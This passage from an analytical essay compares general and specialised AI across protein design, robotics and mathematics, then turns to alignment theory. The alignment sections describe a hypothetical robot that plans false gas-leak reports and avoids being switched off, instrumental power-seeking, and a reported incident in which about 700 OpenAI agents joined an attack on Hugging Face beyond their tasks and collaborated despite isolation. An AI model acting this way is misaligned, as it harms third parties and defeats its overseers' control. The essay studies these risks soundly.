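The general model lost badly at predicting protein shapes, AlphaFold's own task, and did best at fitting molecules into proteins. There are reasons to doubt some of its wins. An unreleased model scored the 43.7%, while GPT-6.2, whose designs were tested for binding in the laboratory, scored slightly below RFdiffusion, a 2023 system that newer specialists may outperform. Faisal adds that the models may have memorised some of the test structures, which were public. Only the second row reports experiments on real proteins. When OpenAI described its own specialised protein model, GPT-4b micro, it cautioned that computer benchmarks for such models are often of limited value,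 because a higher score may not make a model more useful in the laboratory.

In that laboratory test, OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the small proteins, and 35 of them bound to their targets. The 19% for RFdiffusion comes from a separate set of experiments, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. If we take them at face value and treat each design as an independent attempt, a researcher would need to test 20 designs from GPT-6.2 or 11 from RFdiffusion for a 90% chance of at least one success. Nine extra tests are inconvenient but would rarely decide whether a project succeeds. Results differed more between targets than between the two systems, with one target accounting for 18 of the 35 successes and another for only one.

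Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 proposed only the shapes, while a specialised model called SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids and two other specialised models selected which designs to make. The 10.9% hit rate is therefore the result of a combined system in which three of the four models were specialised. On the other hand, users could retarget the general model with a sentence in plain language saying where a protein should attach and how many coils it should have.

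### Robots

Specialised systems seem likely to have an advantage in physical skill, because language models learn mostly from text and images. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times in different rooms, keeping only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes.

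GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. But across all the models tested, the robots put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none put any laundry into the washing machine. Cloth changes shape when a hand touches it, so the effects of handling it are much harder to predict than those of pressing a key. That may be why every model failed at the laundry task, though plates are rigid and the models did almost as badly with them.

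The contest included only language models. RoboColiseum, another simulated test, compared four of them with specialised robot controllers in autumn 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, the language models scored far higher at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialist called Paimon at general handling, which included opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When someone added a hint to grasp the handles, it picked up the pot with both hands. The model could evidently control the arms well enough but lacked the practical knowledge that a pot should be lifted by its handles.

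Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published a few weeks later, gives a more favourable picture. In its index, which combines results from many robot benchmarks, language models ranked first and second, ahead of every system designed for robot control. The two findings are compatible because the index leaders were newer models, and a model with a good average can still lose at particular skills. Playground also tracks the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. On five benchmarks, this share rose from 17% to 25% in a year and then to 43% in three months, though the systems were slow.

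How well a general-purpose model controls a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that older models mostly failed when they had to move the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pre-trained controller. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. When the model could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded 25% of the time on the simpler of two tests. When it steered the arms using what the cameras showed, it succeeded 90% of the time on the harder test, against 30% for conventional control software. But each attempt cost about $5, which is a lot for picking up one object. A factory that repeats the same task a million times a year would do better to pay once for a specialised system.

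### What more time buys

In the popular account, a general intelligence will find a solution "given enough time". A language model can use extra time to reason longer before it answers or to make many separate attempts. Several copies can also share the work.

Longer reasoning can make up for a weaker model. In *LLM CHESS*, OpenAI's o4-mini was clearly better than the older o3-mini at lower reasoning settings, but they played about equally well at the high setting. But extra time is of little use to a model that forgets what it has tried. In RoboColiseum, a model attempted four versions of a task that involved putting a block into a box. It completed all four when it had a record of its earlier actions, but only two when it didn't. In both failures, it picked up the block and then repeated the same unsuccessful placement. In another trial, without feedback on how far its movements had missed,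 the model took an average of 58 minutes per attempt instead of 33, and its success rate fell from 90% to 80%.

People have often gained more from extra time than models have. In 2024 the evaluation organisation METR gave AI agents and human experts the same open-ended problems in machine learning research. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are long out of date, and the point at which people overtake agents has surely moved, but the experiment shows why a score at a single time limit can mislead. Legg and Hutter's quick agent and explorer differed in the same way.

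For repeated attempts, the expected curve is easy to calculate. If each attempt has a probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it within a hundred attempts and more than a 99% chance within five hundred, but if the chance per attempt is zero, even a million attempts won't help. Real sets of problems contain a mixture. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt on five problems out of ten, a 0.1% chance on four, and no chance on the last. On average it solves 5% of the set with one attempt at each problem, 52% with 50 attempts, 66% with 500 and 90% with 5,000. More attempts can't raise the average above 90%, because the model never solves the last problem. Going from 50 attempts to 500 takes ten times as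 many attempts but adds only 14 percentage points, because the model has already solved nearly all the easier problems by 50 attempts and most of the harder ones need more than 500.

Bradley Brown and colleagues measured such a curve in 2024 on a set of real software faults. A language model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts, counting a fault as fixed if at least one attempt worked. That is about 17 percentage points for every tenfold increase in attempts. They could count the successes because software tests showed which repairs worked. When no such test exists, the correct answer has to be selected in some other way. The usual methods, such as taking the most common answer, stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, even where correct answers kept appearing among the samples. Levin's universal search needs a reliable check for the same reason.

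Mathematics provides an impressive recent example. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results that solve open problems or make substantial progress on them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had tried roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) adds that most came from a single agent answering a single prompt, without step-by-step human guidance.

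The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems. If the failures used as much computation as the successes, which is unclear from OpenAI's figures, each family of results took the equivalent of about 32 hours. That is remarkably little for a problem that mathematicians had left open. But the figures cover only one level of computation. With ten times as much, the model might solve many of the remaining 3,600 problems or hardly any, depending on how many of them resemble the last problem in the invented set.

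Checking was a weak point here too. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, writes that OpenAI warned that results without a formal, computer-checkable proof may contain mistakes. The amount of checking varied between results.

General models have also overtaken specialised systems in mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils, two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics solved four of the six problems. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of Gemini, DeepMind's general-purpose model, solved five of the six problems from their ordinary wording, within the pupils' time limit of four and a half hours. Its training included extra work on mathematical reasoning, so specialisation played some part, but the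 same family of models also writes emails and describes photographs.

Teams of agents have a different limit, because some steps have to wait for others. If a tenth of a project must happen in sequence and a hundred agents share the rest perfectly, the project runs about 9 times as fast as it would with one agent (1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9.2). No number of agents could make it run more than 10 times as fast. A team that checks a thousand independent cases can come much closer to a thousandfold gain. Dividing the work helps when the parts don't depend on each other, as with the delivery robot's two half-journeys.

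### General models that use or write specialists

A general model can play chess well by running Stockfish and passing on its moves. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* describes language-model agents that operate robots as they would any other digital tool, though they pause for a long time between commands and are less reliable than established robot software. It is debatable whether such a combination counts as one general system or as a narrow system with a general-purpose interface.

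Legg and Hutter's definition supports counting a language model and the specialised tools it uses as one system, because the definition depends only on what an agent achieves. People also rely on specialised parts, which is why they can walk to the shops without planning each muscle movement. The phone in the opening section fell short of generality because its owner had to choose the app, but a language model can make that choice.

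Whether tools should count towards a system's ability depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Chess tournaments ban phones because organisers want to know what the player can do alone. If tools counted, anyone with Stockfish on their phone would be a better player than Magnus Carlsen. An employer hiring an analyst usually wants to know what the analyst can do with a computer. Both approaches are sensible as long as whoever reports a result also reports which tools were used. In the protein experiment, for example, "GPT-6.2 designed proteins" and "GPT-6.2 and three specialists designed proteins" lead to different guesses about how well GPT-6.2 would do in a field that has no equivalent of SolubleMPNN.

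A specialised tool is better evidence of a model's generality if the model wrote the tool itself. Tools that people built add their knowledge to the system, as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model excelled at reproducing published AI tools for biology. In the humanoid test, the files each model kept from practice were in effect a small specialised tool that it had made for one task. For chess, a model could write a program that uses alpha-beta search, a standard textbook method. The program would then search millions of positions without further calls to the model, and it would keep an exact record of where the pieces were.

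This makes the choice that Goldfeder and colleagues present between specialists and general systems less strict. Their argument about limited capacity holds for a single network that must do everything itself. A model that can write a specialist when it needs one uses computation to build it only then, and can run it with little computation afterwards. The specialist still does the job, as Goldfeder and colleagues could reply, but the model can write another one for the next job.

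The programs a model can write depend on what it knows or can find out. It could probably write a respectable chess program from memory, because the rules and methods are in its training data. It could copy AlphaFold's design, but the copy would be useless without the protein structures that laboratories measured. None of the models wrote a program that could load the washing machine, even with five practice sessions each and complete freedom to write code.

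## What the distinction means for AI alignment

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what the people who build and use them intend. A mistake in a chess engine's objective does little damage. If a programmer accidentally programmed Stockfish to lose as quickly as possible, it would give away its pieces, and the programmer would soon notice. Many alignment theorists expect a similar mistake to be far more serious in a system that can search for plans involving any part of the world. They disagree about whether there would be any warning before such a system arrived, and about whether people could avoid the danger by building only narrow systems.

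### From general search to risk

A chess engine's world model contains pieces and squares, and the opponent appears in it only as a source of moves. The engine can't plan to distract the opponent, because its model doesn't include attention.

Suppose the delivery robot had a much broader model that included people. It could then predict that the council would clear a blocked street after a report of a gas leak. It could also predict that the depot manager would switch off a robot that behaved oddly, and that a robot without power delivers nothing. A search can use these facts just as it uses the location of the bridge, because they also describe what leads to what. The robot and the people in charge of it would now be part of the problem it is solving.

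A wide action space lets the system act on such predictions. Deep Blue could only move chess pieces, but if the robot can send messages, its possible plans include falsely reporting a gas leak, which nobody at the depot may have thought to forbid. If the objective mentions only the parcel, that plan ranks above a late delivery. The designers could add a rule against false reports, but the search would then return the next-best plan, which they might not have considered either.

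Some intermediate steps help with almost any objective. A robot can deliver more parcels if it keeps running or has more money. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, notes that agents would generally benefit from gaining power, whatever their final goals. A system could therefore come into conflict with people even if its objective isn't hostile.

A retargetable search works equally well for a new objective, so its competence neither determines nor reveals what its objective is. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the general claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Armstrong defends a restricted version, which leaves out goals too complicated for the agent to use and goals about the agent's own intelligence, since an agent that wanted to be less capable, for example, wouldn't stay capable for long.

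Armstrong's argument for the orthogonality thesis begins with AIXI, which would pursue whatever reward someone connected to it. Nobody can build AIXI, but we can imagine an agent with similar powers and some goal G trying to design a machine that will pursue G in the real world. Anyone who denies the thesis must hold that, for some G, this agent would fail, and so would a human society with huge resources and a million years to work on the problem. Armstrong considers this an extraordinarily strong claim.

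However, the thesis is about which systems could exist. It doesn't imply that harmful goals are likely, since developers will aim for a small range of goals they want. Armstrong says it matters to developers mainly as a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

In their METR report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, despite recognising that this was outside their assigned tasks. A chess engine could not do anything comparable, whatever its objective. The incident shows that a wide action space matters in practice. It doesn't establish that the agents searched in the way the argument describes, since learned habits might produce similar behaviour.

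### Generality as a threshold

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment, argued in 2023 that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* compares this with Turing completeness, the ability to run any program given enough memory. A machine that falls just short of Turing completeness differs in kind from a computer, because there are programs it can never run.

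The equivalent for minds is the ability to form a new concept for anything and use it immediately in planning. People can reason about a market without following every trader, and about a ball without following its particles, even though markets and balls behave quite differently from their parts. Ruthenis argues that any agent in a world too large to fit in its memory needs this ability, and that there is essentially one way to have it. Each use of it also requires an objective, so on this view a general intelligence must have a goal, though it can be almost any goal.

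Ruthenis thinks language models may only appear to have this ability. If someone tells a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2, although that word probably never appeared as a variable in its training data. Ruthenis thinks training has built an arithmetic procedure with blanks for names and values, which the model fills in from the question. Larger procedures for solving equations or discussing philosophy could work the same way. A model with enough of these procedures would seem general even if it could never make a new one.

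If the threshold view is right, there will be few useful warning signs. A new general component might have little influence on a system that still runs mostly on older procedures, much as modern humans hunted and gathered for thousands of years before they built cities. Researchers who experimented on such a system would mainly learn how to control the older procedures. This early stage might also be very short, because developers already train models with so much computation that a general component could become powerful within a single training run.

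Even if the early stage lasted, people might not recognise it. A new game is a poor test because it may closely resemble games the model has already learned. Inventing a new science would be convincing, but Ruthenis thinks any system able to do so would already be too dangerous to test.

On this view, staying with narrow systems is safe but not very useful. Different branches of mathematics deal with very different objects, so a system that could invent a new branch could also learn to understand and deceive people. Removing the part of the system that handles deception wouldn't help for long, because a general system could build a replacement. Ruthenis still leans towards a better-than-even chance that humanity survives.

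One reader of the essay objected that Turing completeness is a very low threshold. Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells, meets it. Machines that meet it improve gradually, through more memory and better programs. The reader suspected that minds are similar, that other animals already share our basic methods of learning, and that people pulled ahead because language let each generation build on what the last one knew. If so, we passed the threshold long ago, and AI will not make a sudden jump by crossing it.

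Ruthenis replied with an example. Suppose you forgot everything about noughts and crosses, and someone then told you the rules and gave you an hour to think. You could probably beat an opponent who moved at random, without playing a game first. You would see from the rules that the centre square is valuable. Ruthenis holds that animals can't go straight from knowing how something works to knowing what to do about it.

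This ability may come in degrees too. Planning programs that derive heuristics as Pearl proposed are narrow and can't form new concepts as people do, but they do get useful guidance from rules alone.

Recent results contradict some of Ruthenis's forecasts. In 2025, *A Bear Case* predicted that GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would bring "nothing paradigm-shifting", and that training models to reason at length wouldn't generalise much beyond tasks with easily checked answers. The first prediction was wrong. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, and an unreleased OpenAI model made progress on hundreds of open mathematical problems. The second has held up better, since many of the most impressive results are in mathematics, but GPT-6.2's protein designs count against it because only a laboratory can properly check them.

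*4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers*, an essay from late 2025 that also takes the threshold view, gives rough probabilities for what language models will become:

| Scenario | Probability | Could AI systems align their successors? |
|---|---|---|
| They are already generally intelligent | 5% | Possibly in theory, but too unreliable in practice |
| They will suddenly become so | 10% | No, because the methods fail at the jump |
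| They never will, but can automate their own improvement | 5% | No, because progress on human values is hard to check |
| They never will, and can't automate it | 80% | Irrelevant, because these models can't take off |

The same essay said that models might automate formal mathematics without becoming general, because they can recall and combine far more known methods than any person, so success in mathematics doesn't refute it. But it also said that no model had yet done anything innovative, and the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis would ordinarily count as innovative. One could call the algorithm a recombination of known ideas, but so are many human discoveries. No result from a language model can test the threshold view unless its proponents specify in advance what would count as a new idea.

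The results also cast doubt on Ruthenis's claim that useful research requires a dangerous general intelligence. If current models are below the threshold for general intelligence, systems below it can be very useful. If they are above it, a weak general intelligence can exist long enough for people to study it.

A system below the threshold might still be dangerous. In September 2025, replying to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis gave about a 20% chance to a group of outcomes in which language models transform the world or cause human extinction. Ruthenis was also more confident than ever that these models would not scale to AGI.

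### Generality in degrees

If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that "generality isn't all-or-nothing". Humans can't do everything, but they have designed machines that carry them faster than falcons and deeper than whales, even though their distant ancestors rarely built anything harder to make than a spear. On this view, AlphaGo's algorithms are more general than Deep Blue but far less general than humans.

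If generality comes in degrees, the hazard should grow with the range of things a system can predict and influence. Partly general systems should then misbehave in ways that give some warning, and the July incident fits that expectation. But believing that generality comes in degrees needn't make anyone optimistic. Yudkowsky and Soares believe it, and Ruthenis lists them among the people with the least forgiving view of alignment. According to their website, there is no mature theory of generality and no formal way to measure it. People could therefore see a warning without knowing how close they were to a system they couldn't control.

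The safety of narrow systems is also a matter of degree. Keep The Future Human, which argues against building AGI, considers autonomy and capability as well as generality. It regards systems with only one of the three as the least problematic, such as an auction bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) or AlphaGo (highly capable). It considers systems with two of these properties more useful but riskier, and argues that nobody should build a system that has all three in full. It adds that even a controllable tool can do harm, and compares such a tool to a chainsaw and an uncontrollable system to a pet tiger.

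The place of today's general-purpose models in this scheme depends on how they are used. A model has little autonomy when it answers questions in a chat window, and much more when a company lets it run programs for days or control a robot. Limits on generality alone would not distinguish between these uses, because the model's knowledge is the same in both.

Ruthenis argues that the evidence for degrees of general intelligence is compatible with a threshold. People differ in working memory and in how often they concentrate, yet on the threshold view they all have the same general ability. Similarly, a model's test scores could rise gradually even if its internal workings changed suddenly. Researchers would have to examine those workings to find out, and so far they have described planning in detail only in much smaller networks.

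### Generality from many services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a world in which AI can do every task but no single system has to do them all. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services. Each service does a bounded job with limited time and resources, and some services develop new ones when people ask for them. The collection can therefore learn new tasks even if most of the services in it can't. A city is general in a similar way, because it can provide both bread and surgery even if no resident can do both.

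Translation is his main example. A translation system might contain more knowledge of psychology, chemistry and engineering than any person has, but use it only to translate. Developers who train the system for quality and efficiency push it to use its computation for translation, and planning for its own survival would waste that computation. This is a good argument against the view that a broad world model is dangerous by itself. It is less convincing for a job such as running a company, which has no natural end and requires many kinds of action.

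Drexler also separates learning from competence. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. Similarly, developers can train a system, stop its learning, and test the finished version before releasing it. A thousand self-driving cars can collect experience a thousand times as fast as one, and a central team can use it to train an upgrade, so no car has to change its own software on the road.

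Of the three views, this one predicts the most useful warnings. Drexler thought that as many different services appeared, developers would gain experience with behaviour that was "problematic (yet not catastrophic)". He also expected ordinary harms, such as crime and economic disruption, to arrive sooner than people thought. On this view, staying with narrow systems looks more attractive because people can combine them to do everything a general agent could.

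But he didn't think services were always safe. Criminals could use them, and companies could use them to make products more addictive. Someone could also use them to build a dangerous general agent, or an agent with an open-ended goal such as making money. Several connected services might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and he said this possibility needed further study.

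The July incident is a reason to take that last concern seriously. OpenAI gave the agents separate tasks and meant to isolate them from one another, but they worked together anyway. This is evidence that bounded assignments aren't enough to keep agents within bounds. But these agents were persistent and could run programs, so the incident doesn't count against services with few possible actions, such as translation.

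Drexler's expectations about training have proved less accurate. He saw no compelling advantage in training one system on radically different tasks, and thought it implausible that this would be the best way to produce both witty conversation and skilful driving. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that he overlooked foundation models. It interprets his report as saying that developers would train a new model from scratch for each job. Developers now often adapt one broadly trained model instead.

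*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* still credits him with foreseeing millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unit. Current practice partly supports this. Companies run many copies of a model on separate jobs, and OpenAI's protein experiment combined a general model with three specialists. Drexler has kept his central idea in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity" and holds that people can direct even superintelligent abilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that have their own agendas.

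Ruthenis rejects the idea that services could do original research safely. On the threshold view, a service that makes real discoveries must contain a general intelligence, so limiting its official task won't limit what it can think about. Drexler replies that even a highly intelligent system can work on a bounded task. Both could be right about what is possible. If so, safety depends on whether developers can train systems that keep to their tasks.

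### One algorithm or many

The threshold view assumes that general intelligence rests on a single core method, while Drexler's services are a collection of specialists. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* explains why this difference matters for the speed of AI progress. General intelligence is compact if one method that isn't itself a bundle of specialists works efficiently on most real problems. The alternative is an ensemble of specialists, as described in the opening section.

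The two hypotheses differ most in what they predict about transfer. If intelligence is compact, a change that improves an AI's weather forecasts should also help it predict epidemics and share prices. An AI that improved its core method would get better at nearly everything, including AI research, and progress could be very fast. If intelligence is an ensemble, each field may need separate improvements. Progress would be slower, and some levels of ability might never be worth the effort. People would also be more likely to see dangerous abilities arrive one field at a time.

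The essay's argument for slow progress relies partly on diminishing returns, which it derives for a forecaster who earns money much as a bettor or insurer does. The essay acknowledges that this result doesn't hold everywhere. In a contest where the winner takes most of the prize, a slightly better forecast can be worth a great deal.

The essay also reports that six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. It presents this as evidence against a fully general method of perception. Alternatively, the brain may have a general method of learning that produces specialized abilities with practice, which would partly fit both hypotheses.

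Current models provide evidence for both sides. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* says companies pay doctors and other experts to write examples that teach models one skill after another. It compares this to old expert systems, for which specialists turned their reasoning into code, and concludes that the models still lack the "critical core of learning" that an AGI would need. But general-purpose models can now control a simulated humanoid well enough to play a toy piano. That looks like transfer from other subjects, though outsiders can't tell how much robot data the companies used in training.

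Even an AI that could do all AI research might not become good at everything. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes the common inference that superintelligence in every field would arrive soon after AI systems took over their own development. This doubt fits the ensemble hypothesis, because better AI research wouldn't automatically supply the knowledge other fields need.

### Armstrong's doubt

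In 2014, Armstrong questioned whether a general ability would be formidable in every field. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* points out that, despite decades of hope for general intelligence, most of the systems produced had been narrow. Perhaps a generalist is always much weaker than a specialist.

His example rates an AI's social, spatial and scientific abilities from 0 to 100 and multiplies the three scores to get its power. Multiplication favours all-rounders, because one low score reduces the whole product. But suppose the following designs take equal effort to build:

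- (10, 10, 10), with a power of 1,000
- (20, 20, 5), with a power of 2,000
- (100, 5, 5), with a power of 2,500

The specialist wins. Armstrong supposes that when it is combined with a spatial specialist, (5, 100, 5), the two interfere with each other and produce (21, 21, 5). The combined system has a power of 2,205, less than that of either specialist alone. If each had kept its best ability, the result would have been (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000.

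The numbers are invented, so they show only that the idea is coherent. If it is right, the most dangerous AI might have very little general ability and an overwhelming advantage in one field, such as persuasion. Building only narrow systems would then not guarantee safety. Armstrong was still convinced that general intelligence was possible and was the most worrying kind.

One reader objected that a narrow system has only one way to gain power, while a general system can search through many and choose the easiest. Another argued that people have learned thousands of occupations, such as chemical engineering, before evolution could produce specialists for them. Armstrong replied that human success also depended on knowledge built up over a long time, and that a little understanding and planning may achieve a lot. A third reader noted that a narrow tool gains some general ability as soon as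 a person uses it, because the person supplies the judgement the tool lacks.

Armstrong's assumption that different abilities are hard to join now looks too pessimistic. A language model can call a protein model or a chess engine as a separate program without making either one less capable. His uneven scores look more realistic, since the models that learn new games quickly and prove theorems still can't load a washing machine, though a system can be dangerous without that skill.
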